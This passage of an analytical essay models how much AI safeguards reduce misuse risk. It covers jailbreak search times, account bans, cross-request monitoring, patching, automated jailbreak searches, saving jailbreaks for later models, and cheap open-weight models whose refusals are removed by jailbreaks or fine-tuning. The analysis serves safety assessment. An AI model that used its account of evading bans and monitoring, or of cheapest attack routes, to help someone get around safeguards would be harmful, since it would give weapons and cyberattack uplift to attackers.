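But Habryka was talking about narrow jailbreaks, and accepted that universal ones were much harder to find. He argued that if they were easy to find, someone would have published one and everyone else could paste it in. If universal jailbreaks are that hard to find, an attacker may have to spend the ten hours repeatedly. If each of the 200 requests in the example needed its own ten-hour jailbreak, the safeguards would add 50 weeks and remove 97% of the added risk.

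The true figure is probably between these extremes. Much of a weapons project consists of ordinary laboratory questions that no classifier should block. If only ten of the 200 requests need a jailbreak, jailbreaking takes 100 hours, or two and a half weeks, and the safeguards remove about 12% of the added risk. Attackers should also get faster with practice, since a trick that works on one question may work on a similar one with small changes. Habryka and Anthropic could therefore agree that each jailbreak takes ten hours and still disagree about the risk, because it depends on how many jailbreaks an attacker needs.

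Several people challenged the ten-hour figure. Habryka had relied on a widely publicised test in which a team got an Anthropic model to produce what looked like instructions for making sarin. A commenter, Drake, pointed out that sarin is a chemical weapon and that Anthropic had explicitly excluded chemical weapons from the protections it announced at the time. Drake expected biological jailbreaks to be significantly harder, especially against the classifiers of 2026, but agreed that Anthropic's focus on universal jailbreaks was not well justified if attackers could develop their own jailbreaks.

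A member of the team behind the test confirmed that Drake was right. The team had since found a way past the biological filters as well, which it reported and Anthropic's safeguards now block. Finding it took closer to 40 hours of work, and the method was general enough to extract information in a range of settings. This is the only figure in the exchange for a biological jailbreak that someone had actually found. In the example, 40 hours corresponds to the one-week delay, which removes 5% of the added risk. Habryka's conclusion therefore holds despite a fourfold error in the estimate, at least for attackers as skilled as that team.

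Another commenter argued that even if each jailbreak took only about ten hours to find, the search would involve many suspicious requests, which would make the attacker much easier to catch. The uplift model can represent bans as lost time. If a ten-hour search led to 20 bans, and each new account took a week to set up, the safeguards would add about 20 weeks and remove two thirds of the risk. The model can't represent an arrest, which would end the project.

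A further reply is that someone who doesn't already know the right answer may be unable to tell when a jailbreak has worked. An attacker might get half a dozen false answers before a true one and not know which is true. To measure this problem, Clymer and colleagues suggest that the developer hide the correct answers from testers and add a heavy time penalty for each wrong answer they submit, since a novice who relied on a wrong answer would lose time too. They call this the most realistic design, but their main example has no such penalty. A developer that follows the main example will therefore underestimate the effort required of a novice who can't check the assistant's answers.

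### Six assumptions and which way they err

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the uplift model. They say that some are false, but that a developer can make all of them conservative, so that any error leads it to overestimate the risk. Without that adjustment, most of the assumptions can lead the developer to underestimate the risk.

The most important assumption is that the assistant affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes. A good assistant may also help people who would have failed however long they worked. Suppose the unprotected assistant raises the share of finished projects that succeed from one in ten to three in ten. Safeguards that add 60 weeks then leave 0.020 successes a year, which is three times the level without AI. The delay would have to reach 82 weeks to cancel the added risk. The success curves could include this effect, because the curve with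 the assistant can be higher as well as earlier. But *D* is the same in every equation, so the uplift model leaves out the risk that AI makes a successful attack deadlier.

Counting only time can also make the risk look too high, because the calculation leaves out people who never start for fear that the developer will report them to the police, and people who lack the skill to find a jailbreak however long they try. Money counts only indirectly. The testers get a cash budget like a novice's and may buy jailbreaks on the black market, so a jailbreak on sale for $5,000 would show up as a large saving of time. A dollar figure such as FAR.AI's $58 for Grok cannot go into the equations until someone converts it into weeks.

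The uplift model also assumes that novices can succeed only if they spend at least two weeks on the attempt, so it leaves out any harm that takes just a few requests. For such a harm, a narrow jailbreak is nearly as useful as a universal one, and the attack may be over before the developer notices that its safeguards have failed. Clymer and colleagues give the developer a month to correct a dangerous deployment and leave fast attacks as an open question.

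This gap is serious for cyberattacks. In AISI's test, GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours to compromise a simulated company network. A real criminal would also need time to choose a victim and collect the money, but the whole operation could still take less than two weeks. In that case, the uplift model would not count it as an attempt, so we can't infer anything about attacks of this kind from a low result.

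Another assumption is that a fixed number of attempts happen each year, spread evenly. The result is too low if the assistant encourages people who wouldn't otherwise have tried, and too high if the reputation of its safeguards deters people. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimates that capable AI would roughly double the share of science and engineering graduates who try to make a virus for an attack, from about 0.03 to 0.06 per million each year. Doubling the attempts in the example from 10 to 20 would double the successes at every level of safeguards, and a 60-week delay would no longer be enough to restore the original risk.

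Clymer and colleagues also treat attempts as independent. Correlation alone does not change the average number of successes, but it can make them happen close together. The greater danger is that attackers share what they find. If one posts a universal jailbreak online, *E*(*r*) falls to almost zero for all the others, and a risk estimate made before the leak becomes far too low.

Attackers in the uplift model make the same requests in the same order as they would with an unprotected assistant, but take longer. Real attackers can change their plans, so the model can overestimate the delay. Suppose ten of the 20 weeks that the safeguards add come from a few requests that are hard to get past them, and attackers can find those answers in a textbook in two weeks. The delay then falls to 12 weeks, and the expected successes rise from 0.050 to 0.074. Red-team measurements partly offset this overestimate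 because testers may choose the easiest requests first, whereas a real project needs particular answers in a particular order.

The last assumption is that a novice makes a fixed number of requests per day and gains nothing from making more. Clymer and colleagues advise developers to set this number at the most a novice could use, to err on the side of caution. The assumption is plausible for someone who has to do laboratory work between requests, but it fits poorly in much of cybercrime, where software can send thousands of requests without waiting for a person.

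Clymer and colleagues describe their model as "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters" but argue that it is better than no model. It is most useful when the answer is clear-cut. If evading the safeguards takes attackers longer than using the assistant saves them, the developer needs only a rough idea of how persistent attackers are. If evasion takes an afternoon and the assistant saves a year, no plausible distribution of persistence would make the safeguards adequate.

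### What experts expect safeguards to achieve

Most of the inputs come from experts, whose forecasts are also the main evidence on how much safeguards would reduce the risk in practice. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) is the largest survey on the subject. It asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters for the annual probability in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people, and how that probability would change if AI reached various levels of ability.

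The median expert put the risk at 0.3%. That estimate rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory experiments, and to 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make live influenza virus.

The experts also estimated what countermeasures would achieve in the influenza scenario. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the summary by the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the survey, describes two measures. Developers of the most capable models would have to keep them closed and protect them against jailbreaks, and major economies would require companies that sell synthetic genetic material to screen their customers and orders. With both measures in place, the experts' median estimate fell from 1.25% to 0.4%.

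That would undo about nine tenths of the increase. If each epidemic killed only the minimum of 100,000 people, the package would prevent 850 expected deaths a year. But the 0.4% is for both measures together, so it doesn't show how much of the reduction comes from the AI safeguards. In the illustrative calculation, safeguards alone would have to add about 38 weeks to achieve the same reduction, far more than Habryka's ten hours or the 40 hours the testers reported. Either the experts were imagining much stronger safeguards than developers had at the time, or they expected most of the reduction to come from the screening of orders.

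The same experts underestimated AI progress. Most participants thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025.

A separate panel of 77 forecasters later made the opposite mistake and overestimated how much AI would help beginners in a laboratory. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) describes a trial by the nonprofit Active Site in which 153 novices had eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Half had only the internet, and the other half also had language models from mid-2025, some without their biological safeguards. The median forecaster expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to finish all three tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%.

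Those percentages amount to about five people in one group and four in the other, too few to rule out even a doubling of the success rate. The AI models of mid-2025 may have given novices no uplift on these tasks, in which case safeguards on them had no harm of this kind to prevent, but these results can't establish that. Models have also improved a great deal since then.

After learning the results, the 65 forecasters who answered again lowered their median estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. Thirty of them did not change their estimate. This survey defined the outbreak a little more broadly, as one causing 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion of damage, and included accidents. The panel also considered a future trial in which 25% of the AI group and 5% of the internet group succeed. That result would raise their median estimate to 0.7%, so the forecasters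 expect a fivefold gain in laboratory skill to roughly double the risk. A developer that put the full gain from such a trial into the uplift model would get a much larger effect than these forecasters expect.

Anthropic has had similar trouble interpreting the evidence. Karnofsky wrote that the company switched on stronger protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

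Righetti's own calculation is closer to the uplift model. It multiplies six estimates, including the number of people with a given level of training, the share who could make a virus, the share who would try in a given year and the number who would die in an epidemic. It covers only lone attackers and very small groups. If AI could competently coach people through both the laboratory work and the planning, and nobody took countermeasures, the yearly chance of an epidemic from such an attack would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the work gave somewhat lower median estimates of the yearly chance, rising from 0.1% to 0.6%.

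Combining Righetti's figures with the illustrative calculation gives a rough estimate of how many lives safeguards could save. Safeguards that removed 67% of the 12,000 added deaths would save about 8,000 lives a year on average. Even a one-week delay, which removes only 5%, would save about 600. Habryka may be right that ten hours makes little difference to a serious attacker, but a safeguard that slightly reduces a large risk can still be worth its cost.

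These totals are extremely uncertain. Righetti's 90% range for the chance of an epidemic with AI help runs from 0.15% to 13% a year, and the lower end is the same as the central estimate without AI. Before the panel of 77 knew the results of the trial, the middle half of its forecasts of a major outbreak ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold difference. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, calls checking such estimates against reality a key unresolved challenge and notes that different groups of experts disagree. It rates specialists in the field as the most valid source of estimates, but the virologists were the least accurate group at predicting the Active Site trial and the superforecasters the most accurate.

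The developer can avoid part of this uncertainty by calculating only the share of the added harm that its safeguards remove. The number of attempts and the damage per success multiply every term in the uplift model, so they cancel in that share. In the example, a one-week delay removes 5% of the added harm whether there are ten attempts a year or one every ten years. The developer can use that percentage to compare two safeguards, but it still needs the uncertain totals to decide whether the remaining harm is below its risk threshold.

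## Allowing for detection, patching and cheaper attacks over time

The uplift model requires an attack cost, which developers usually measure before releasing an AI model. That figure can be too low because it may leave out bans, police reports and patches. It can also become too high within months as people share jailbreaks and better tools for finding them.

A small group of testers estimates the attack cost, and a far larger group then gets access to the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (June 2026) reports that the model's safeguards were tested for thousands of hours in total and that the model was deployed to hundreds of millions of people. If there are 200 million users and one in 100,000 spends two hours trying to break the safeguards, that adds 4,000 hours of searching, more than the 3,700 hours in which Anthropic's 2025 public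 contest produced one universal jailbreak. Anthropic thinks people will probably find universal jailbreaks eventually.

### Bans, identity checks and police reports

In the example safety case, the developer temporarily suspends an account that repeatedly makes suspicious requests. If the requests continue, it warns the user and then bans the account. Staff review the worst cases and report them to the authorities. New customers have to prove who they are, so a banned user can't simply sign up again.

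The developer measures the delay from bans separately and adds it to the testers' times, which gives testers a reason to be as careful as a real attacker. The team that tests the identity checks can't break the law, so Clymer and colleagues have experts estimate how much time a criminal would save by breaking it. The developer needs to test each set of identity checks only once.

The result depends heavily on how long it takes to replace an account. In the earlier calculation, 20 bans that each delayed the attacker by a week removed two thirds of the added risk. If replacing an account took two days, the same 20 bans would remove only about a quarter of it.

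The limited evidence suggests that banned users regain access in days rather than weeks, at least if they are experienced. The platform whose accounts Anthropic banned in May 2026 was back within days, though its operator was serving dozens of scientists and probably had more practice than a lone novice would. Some attackers avoid the identity check by using someone else's account. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) reports misuse through credentials stolen from business customers, and warns that sophisticated attackers can spread their work over several accounts. Clymer and colleagues describe a hypothetical developer, so they don't measure the delay. A developer that assumes each ban delays an attacker by a week, without testing this, may overestimate its safeguards.

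Bans matter most to attackers who need many attempts, but FAR.AI's formula for the cost of a jailbreak leaves bans out. An attacker using FAR.AI's quick tests against one of the unbroken models would need about 2,670 attempts on average, even at the highest success rate consistent with the results. If the developer blocks nearly all of these attempts and bans an account after 50 blocked requests, the search would use up about 53 accounts. Replacing them at two days each would take 15 weeks, which is probably a bigger obstacle to a novice than the roughly $1,100 the attempts might cost.

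Each failure also adds to the risk of arrest. If every blocked request has a 0.1% chance of leading to a police investigation, someone who makes 40 of them has a 4% chance of being investigated, and someone who makes 2,670 has a 93% chance. This raises *q* in the payoff condition for a criminal, and it lowers *p*₁ for a would-be mass murderer because the police may arrive before the attack. An expert who succeeds within a few tries avoids most of this risk, so detection widens the gap in attack cost between experts and novices.

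That protection is weaker if attackers switch between different companies' models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes an attacker who tries several models until they give up, create enough suspicious activity for security staff to notice, or find a model they can break. Unless the companies share information, each sees only the activity on its own models.

### Looking for patterns across requests

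A classifier that checks one request at a time can block hundreds of attempts without revealing that they are all part of one search for a jailbreak. This is the main reason for the rule in Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. Since 9 June 2026, the company has kept prompts and answers for 30 days on Fable 5 and models of similar ability, even for business customers that had arranged for it to keep nothing. Anthropic explains that some attackers send hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will work, and that espionage and extortion campaigns also become visible only across many requests. The records also help it study and fix jailbreaks.

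UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* (2026) also recommends that developers combine traffic from many interactions when monitoring for misuse, because better classifiers may not be enough against automated attacks.

Many regulated businesses found the rule hard to accept, and Anthropic changed it less than three months after introducing it, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. Under the new rule, customers can keep the records in their own cloud storage. Automated systems still search a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse, but they send their warnings to the customer's staff instead of Anthropic's. Until this system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5 and its successors for internal work with no retention. OpenAI had announced a month earlier that it would monitor its most capable models without keeping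 prompts or answers.

The change probably matters little for a lone attacker with an ordinary account, which the exemption doesn't cover. It matters more for stolen accounts. The affiliates of ShinyHunters used one victim's key for about three weeks, so a 30-day record would have covered the whole period. If the next stolen key belongs to a company whose data isn't retained, Anthropic will have far fewer records to connect.

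The 30-day retention period is also short compared with the length of some plots. If a novice asks five questions a week for 40 weeks, the record holds only about 20 of the 200 questions at any time, although Anthropic keeps conversations longer if its systems have flagged them.

### Patching and bounties

A developer can also make attackers keep finding new jailbreaks by patching old ones soon after someone uses them. In the example safety case, the developer collects jailbreaks from its classifiers, the internet and a bounty programme, adds them to its training data, and updates the model and classifiers every 24 hours.

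Clymer and colleagues assume that a novice can benefit from at most three answers a day, because the rest of the project takes up their time. A universal jailbreak might therefore yield only three answers before it stops working. Suppose each jailbreak takes 40 hours to find, as the biological one discussed earlier did. An attacker who needed a jailbreak for all 200 requests in the illustrative project would have to find 67. That would take 67 weeks of full-time work, more than the 60 weeks the assistant saves. If only ten requests needed a jailbreak, the attacker would have to find four. Patching would then increase the delay from one week to four, and remove 19% of the added risk instead of 5%.

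This assumes that every search starts from nothing, although in practice the attacker has learned something from the first jailbreak. Timm and colleagues found that developers patch the exact wording of attacks that circulate widely, but the underlying mechanisms still work in a new form. If each replacement took five hours instead of 40, all 67 jailbreaks would take about nine weeks to find, and the safeguards would remove 39% of the added risk instead of all of it.

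Patching is difficult to test realistically. A tester who finds a universal jailbreak can use it on every request before the next daily update, while a novice working in a laboratory would need only a few answers each day. Clymer and colleagues therefore have the developer patch the test system after every three answers or every 24 hours, whichever comes first. If testers rarely find a jailbreak, there are too few patches to judge how well patching works. The developer can then make several variations of one jailbreak, give them to different testers, and see how far each tester gets.

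Bounties bring in jailbreaks that the developer hasn't found itself. The hypothetical developer also buys jailbreaks on the black market whenever the price falls below what a novice might pay, which in the safety case is at most $30,000. The seller can sell the same text again, but once the developer has a copy, it can patch the jailbreak and make all the other copies worthless. Buying jailbreaks may also encourage people to look for more to sell, so the developer has to patch them faster than people can find new ones.

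### How long a developer has to respond

Daily patches may not be enough if someone discovers an attack that the developer can't quickly block. Clymer and colleagues simulated a deployment in which novices start their attempts at random times and a universal jailbreak suddenly makes the safeguards useless. On average across many runs, risk rose quickly after the jailbreak but took three months to pass the developer's threshold, and it eventually settled well above its original level.

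The developer in the safety case promises to correct a dangerous deployment within one month of identifying it, by improving its safeguards or, if that fails, by restricting access. The risk takes three months to reach the threshold, so the developer has about two months to notice the jailbreak. Correcting the deployment within a month seems feasible. Fable 5 returned on 1 July 2026, 19 days after the US government restricted it over a jailbreak, and AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reports that the jailbreak had been addressed.

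The simulation gives the developer this much time because the attacks are slow. It makes three assumptions:

- Once the safeguards fail, the assistant is as useful to attackers as one with no safeguards.
- Attackers who are partway through a project keep the progress they have made and then work faster.
- The jailbreak doesn't change how many people attempt an attack, or when.

The last assumption is the most doubtful. News of a working jailbreak could attract people who would not otherwise have tried and prompt many of them to start in the same week.

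The three months also depend on how far below the threshold the risk was initially. In the illustrative project, safeguards that add 20 weeks leave an expected 0.050 successes a year. If they suddenly fail, everyone already at work speeds up by half, so the rate jumps to 0.075 at once and then climbs. The developer would have almost 12 weeks before the risk passed a threshold of 0.10, but less than three weeks if the threshold were 0.08. In that second case, a one-month deadline would be too long. A developer that releases a model with risk just below its threshold therefore has to respond much faster than one that leaves a wide margin.

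No deadline of this kind works for harms that take only a few days, as many cyberattacks do. Even a patch within 24 hours could arrive too late to stop an intrusion as fast as GPT-6.2 Astra's median run of 15.4 hours in AISI's test. An automated attack also needn't be limited to three answers a day. For these harms, a developer can't count on patching to limit the damage from the first use of a jailbreak. It has to rely on safeguards that work before or during the attack, such as giving the riskiest abilities only to customers it has checked, or cutting off a suspicious session immediately.

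### Shared and automated attacks

Patches make attacks harder, but attackers also learn from one another. FAR.AI reports that the building blocks of some of its successful jailbreaks could be found in about 15 minutes on public forums and code repositories. Even after developers patch a published jailbreak, the next attacker doesn't have to come up with the idea, which is the hardest part.

In February 2026, UK AISI reported that an automated search had found universal jailbreaks for two of the best-defended systems, at a running cost of about $330 for one and $210 for the other. Those amounts are a small part of the total cost. The technique took months to develop, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with UK AISI's help. At $200 an hour, three weeks of that researcher's time would be worth $24,000. UK AISI also used accounts that were exempt from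 bans, and notes that a standard account would probably have been banned after repeated flags. Both companies have since added defences against the technique.

Such a tool needs to be developed only once, so if a working version became public, later attackers would pay little more than the running cost and the price of replacing banned accounts. UK AISI withheld the code and some details for this reason. If a tool did become public, most of the remaining attack cost would come from account bans and monitoring, and an AI developer that had relied on the difficulty of the search would have very little protection left.

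Newer models aren't always harder to break. When Timm and colleagues compared Grok 4.5 with its predecessor, Grok 4.3, expert-built attacks produced ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more. Davies, who has seen several companies' safeguards improve, expects attacks to keep improving too, because every advance by defenders has so far led AISI's team to build more sophisticated attacks.

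### Whether cheaper AI makes attacks cheaper

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) calculated for the research group Epoch AI that the lowest cost of reaching a given benchmark score fell about 13-fold a year. At that rate, FAR.AI's $14,200 floor would fall to about $1,100 after one year and $84 after two.

The decline is fastest when a level of performance is new, starting at 75-fold a year and slowing to 4.7-fold after two years. This could matter for misuse because a dangerous ability is likely to be new when developers first worry about it. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a lower estimate of five- to tenfold a year.

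But these rates don't apply directly to jailbreaks. Roodman and Bye tracked whichever model was cheapest at a given score, while an attacker has to pay for the model they want to break. FAR.AI's dollar figures depend mostly on what the target's developer charges, since they count API credits, as The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* explains. If the developer keeps the same price and safeguards, 10,000 attempts will cost as much next year as they do now.

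A new model can even cost more to attack than its predecessor. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Anthropic set Fable 5's price at twice that of its previous flagship, Opus 4.8, so the same number of equally long attempts would cost twice as much. *The Price of Progress* similarly found that the cost of running benchmarks stayed flat or rose, even though the price of any fixed level of performance was falling.

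The 13-fold rate is a better guide to the cost of the attacker's own tools. An attacker can use any sufficiently capable model to write attacks or grade the answers, and can switch whenever a cheaper one comes out. Suppose these tools account for a tenth of the cost of a $14,200 attack and the rest goes on the target model. If only the tools get 13 times cheaper, the total falls to about $12,900 after a year. If the tools account for half, it falls to about $7,600. Both totals are well above the $1,100 or so that results from applying the 13-fold rate to the whole cost.

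An attacker who needs only today's level of ability could also wait a year and attack a cheaper model that is just as capable. Each attempt might then cost a thirteenth as much, but the total cost also depends on how many attempts it takes to break the new model's safeguards. The total would fall 13-fold if that number stayed the same, but the attacker would save nothing if it rose 13-fold.

The largest savings may come from labour. Seven hours of expert work cost $1,400 at the rate used earlier, and cheaper computing doesn't reduce that while a person has to do the work. Once a model can do it, this cost will also fall with the price of AI. Developers therefore need to repeat the test with current prices and tools instead of dividing an old measurement by 13 every year.

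### Jailbreaks saved for a better model

Repeated tests and monitoring can still miss a jailbreak that someone has found but not used. A skilled attacker may prefer to keep it for a later model that can do more damage or earn more money. The essay *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* describes this choice with a simple model. Let *h* be the half-life of a jailbreak, meaning the number of months after which it has a 50% chance of still working. Let *τ* be the number of months in which AI capabilities double. The essay assumes that each doubling adds the same amount to the value of an attack, so a jailbreak worth $100 now is worth $200 after one doubling and $300 after two. The expected value of waiting *w* months, compared with using the jailbreak now, is then

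(1 + *w*/*τ*) × 2^(−*w*/*h*)

The first factor rises as models improve, and the second falls as the jailbreak becomes less likely to work. The value is highest when

*w* = *h*/ln 2 − *τ*

or at once, if that number is negative. The essay takes 4.3 months as the doubling time, based on the length of tasks that models can complete, as measured by the evaluation group METR. The formula then gives these results:

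| Half-life of the jailbreak | Best time to wait | Expected value compared with using it now |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Almost none | The same |
| 6 months | 4.4 months | 1.2 times |
| 12 months | 13 months | 1.9 times |
| 24 months | 30 months | 3.4 times |

If attackers save their best jailbreaks for later models, developers won't see those jailbreaks in use. A developer might conclude from months of failed attacks that its safeguards are expensive to break, even though someone already has a jailbreak that will cost almost nothing to use on the next model. Monitoring can't find a jailbreak that nobody is using, so the developer can close it only by chance, for example when a tester finds the same weakness.

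The essay offers no direct evidence that attackers hoard jailbreaks. Its author thinks it reasonably likely that some very well-funded groups do, because governments and others are known to stockpile software exploits. The analogy is imperfect because exploits seem to last much longer than jailbreaks. The essay cites an estimate that the median unknown software flaw survives for about five years before someone discloses it, whereas a jailbreak has to keep working on new models with new safeguards.

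The model also leaves out reasons to attack now. A criminal may need the money, fear arrest before the better AI model arrives, or expect a rival to use the same jailbreak first. But waiting becomes more attractive if the value of an attack grows faster than the essay assumes. An attacker who wants mass casualties and finds current AI models can't help enough would have a particularly strong reason to wait.

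Faster patching reduces this incentive. With a doubling time of 4.3 months, owners no longer gain by waiting once a jailbreak's half-life falls below about three months. Developers can shorten the half-life by fixing whole families of attacks instead of single prompts, and by changing their safeguards between models. A bounty can also help if it pays more than the jailbreak is worth to its owner. Someone who could make $10,000 from a jailbreak today, and expects it to have a half-life of a year, would want at least $19,000 for it. Bounties work only on owners willing to sell, who probably include many criminals but few states and hardly any would-be mass murderers.

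## Checking for cheaper routes to the same capability

An attacker wants dangerous help and seldom cares which company's model it comes from. If one model costs $14,000 to break and another source gives equally good help for $200, the attacker will spend the $200, and raising the first price to $1 million would deter nobody. The cheapest source of equally good help therefore sets a ceiling on useful attack cost:

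ceiling = min(*C*₂, *C*₃, …, *C*ₖ)

*C*₂ to *C*ₖ are the costs of every route except breaking the model in question. These routes include other companies' models, open-weight models, stolen model weights, hired experts and published literature.

The cheapest route differs between attackers. Stealing a model's weights probably takes a group in the upper half of RAND's five levels of attacker capability, but a state that already employs the hackers may find theft cheaper than getting past a classifier. A ransomware gang can hire an expert more safely than a lone terrorist can. Published literature is free, although using it takes time and skill. If language models really gave novices no uplift in the Active Site trial, those novices had reason to spend almost nothing on getting past a model's safeguards.

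An attacker can also use whichever route is easiest for each step of a project. Suppose an open-weight model can answer 190 of the 200 requests in the illustrative weapons project. The attacker then needs to jailbreak the protected model for only the other ten. If each of those takes ten hours, the safeguards remove about 12% of the added risk, down from 97%, as calculated earlier.

### A weaker model at a lower price

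Most alternatives are worse than the model the developer is protecting, so the ceiling needs an allowance for quality. Let *p*₁ be the attacker's chance of success with the protected model and *p*₂ the chance with the alternative. If the risk of arrest is the same for both, the attacker still prefers the protected model as long as

*C*₁ < *C*₂ + (*p*₁ − *p*₂)*V*

The right-hand side is the new ceiling. Above it the attacker switches, and further increases in *C*₁ change nothing.

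FAR.AI's modelled cost of finding a universal jailbreak in the cyber domain was $206 for Grok 4.5 and more than $14,200 for Claude Fable 5. The example below applies these costs to the ransomware crew from earlier, which hopes for $2 million and has a 5% chance of success without AI and 15% with the best model. Nobody has measured how much less a real crew would achieve with Grok, so the first column is invented.

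| Crew's chance of success with Grok | Most it would pay to break Fable 5 instead | What a higher price would achieve |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | $206 | Nothing |
| 12% | $60,206 | Chance of success falls from 15% to 12% |
| 6% | $180,206 | Chance of success falls from 15% to 6% |

If the two models are equally useful, any money Anthropic spends raising the attack cost above $206 is wasted on this crew. If Grok is somewhat worse, an attack cost of $14,200 is still too low to make the crew switch to it. If a higher cost makes the crew switch, the benefit is only the difference in usefulness between the two models.

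The would-be mass murderer's only constraint is a budget. With $8,000 left for AI, this attacker can't afford a $14,200 search but can easily afford Grok. In this case, Fable 5's safeguards reduce the attacker's chance of success from *p*₁ to *p*₂.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* argues from the spread in its prices that the security of the whole ecosystem depends greatly on the weakest models an attacker can reach. The spread supports this for cyber, chemical, explosive and radiological or nuclear requests. In biology, however, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for any of the four models, including Grok, so a bioterrorist choosing among them would not have found one that was obviously cheaper to attack. FAR.AI's $14,200 floor may be much too high, for the reasons given earlier, but that doubt applies equally to all four models.

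### Models that anyone can download

Open-weight models remove that protection. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a leading Chinese open-weight model, in May 2026. The model refused every direct harmful request, but three attacks got harmful help on 98% to 100% of requests in every domain, including biology. The attacks took about 15, 45 and 150 minutes of an attacker's time, or $50 to $500 at $200 an hour.

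The 15-minute attack was also the most successful, at 100%, and it needed almost no skill. Someone had published it on social media for an earlier DeepSeek model, and it worked on the new one without changes. The jailbroken model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding, so there was little jailbreak tax.

Struppek and colleagues used DeepSeek's online service, where the company could still add a classifier or ban accounts. An attacker running a private copy of the model avoids both defences, as well as the risk of a police investigation, which grows with each blocked request.

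Later releases have not been much harder to break. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) tested Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*. The model helped with 0.3% of direct harmful requests and up to 99.4% under attack. GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in August 2026, is particularly good at hacking. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) bypassed its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time with simple techniques that failed against Claude. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but their result is close to FAR.AI's for the other two models.

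Someone with a private copy of a model doesn't need a jailbreak, because they can remove its refusals altogether with further training. In 2023 Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish did this to versions of Meta's Llama 2 with up to 70 billion parameters for less than $200. A year later Dmitrii Volkov did it to the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 in half an hour on one graphics processor. Renting the processor for that long would cost about a dollar.

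Today's best open models are much larger. Kimi K3.1 Pro has roughly 3 trillion parameters, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Compressed to four bits per parameter, it would take up 1.5 terabytes and need at least 19 A100 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. At $1.50 an hour per chip, running it would cost about $29 an hour, and retraining it would need more chips. A lone attacker could afford to rent this hardware for a few days, but setting it up would take real technical skill, so most novices would probably find a published jailbreak easier.

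Some companies also let customers fine-tune closed models, so fine-tuning is another route to include when calculating the minimum attack cost. *Illusory Safety* (2025) reports that fine-tuning could undo the safeguards of GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro, then the strongest models their makers let customers fine-tune. A developer that measures only the cost of jailbreaking its chatbot may therefore overlook a cheaper route to the same capability.

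### How far open models trail

How much these cheap routes matter depends on how capable open models are. In December 2025, AISI put the gap between open and closed models at four to eight months. The most recent estimate of the gap in general ability is shorter. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that on 3 December 2026 the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched the score the best closed model had reached 93 days earlier. Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months on its own index.

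These indexes probably understate how far behind open models are. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions but eight to ten months on tests with private questions. AISI suggests that trailing developers may tune their models more heavily for well-known tests.

Estimates for hacking are more relevant to misuse. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two open models from the first half of 2026, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, trailed the frontier by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. UK AISI warns against applying its result to other abilities, so the gap in biology could be longer or shorter.

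A gap of a few months can still mean a large difference in what an attacker can do. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), UK AISI and CAISI, its American government counterpart, asked each model to build exploits for 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. With their safeguards off, the best American models achieved the most serious outcome, the ability to run any code, for an average of 20 flaws, while Kimi K3 achieved it for none.

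Kimi K3 did better against a simulated company network with weak defences, completing the whole attack in one run out of ten, but the two best closed models did so in six and seven. An attacker who can keep trying would need about ten runs with Kimi K3 for each success, compared with one or two with the best models. The extra runs are a modest expense if nobody notices the failures, but a real victim might notice the first one. In the exploit test, extra runs may not help at all if the model lacks the ability.

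Running costs favour the open models. UK AISI found that on tasks both models solved every time, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and the open model DeepSeek-V4-Pro cost $0.28. For tasks within its ability, the open model is cheaper even before counting the cost of jailbreaking the closed one.

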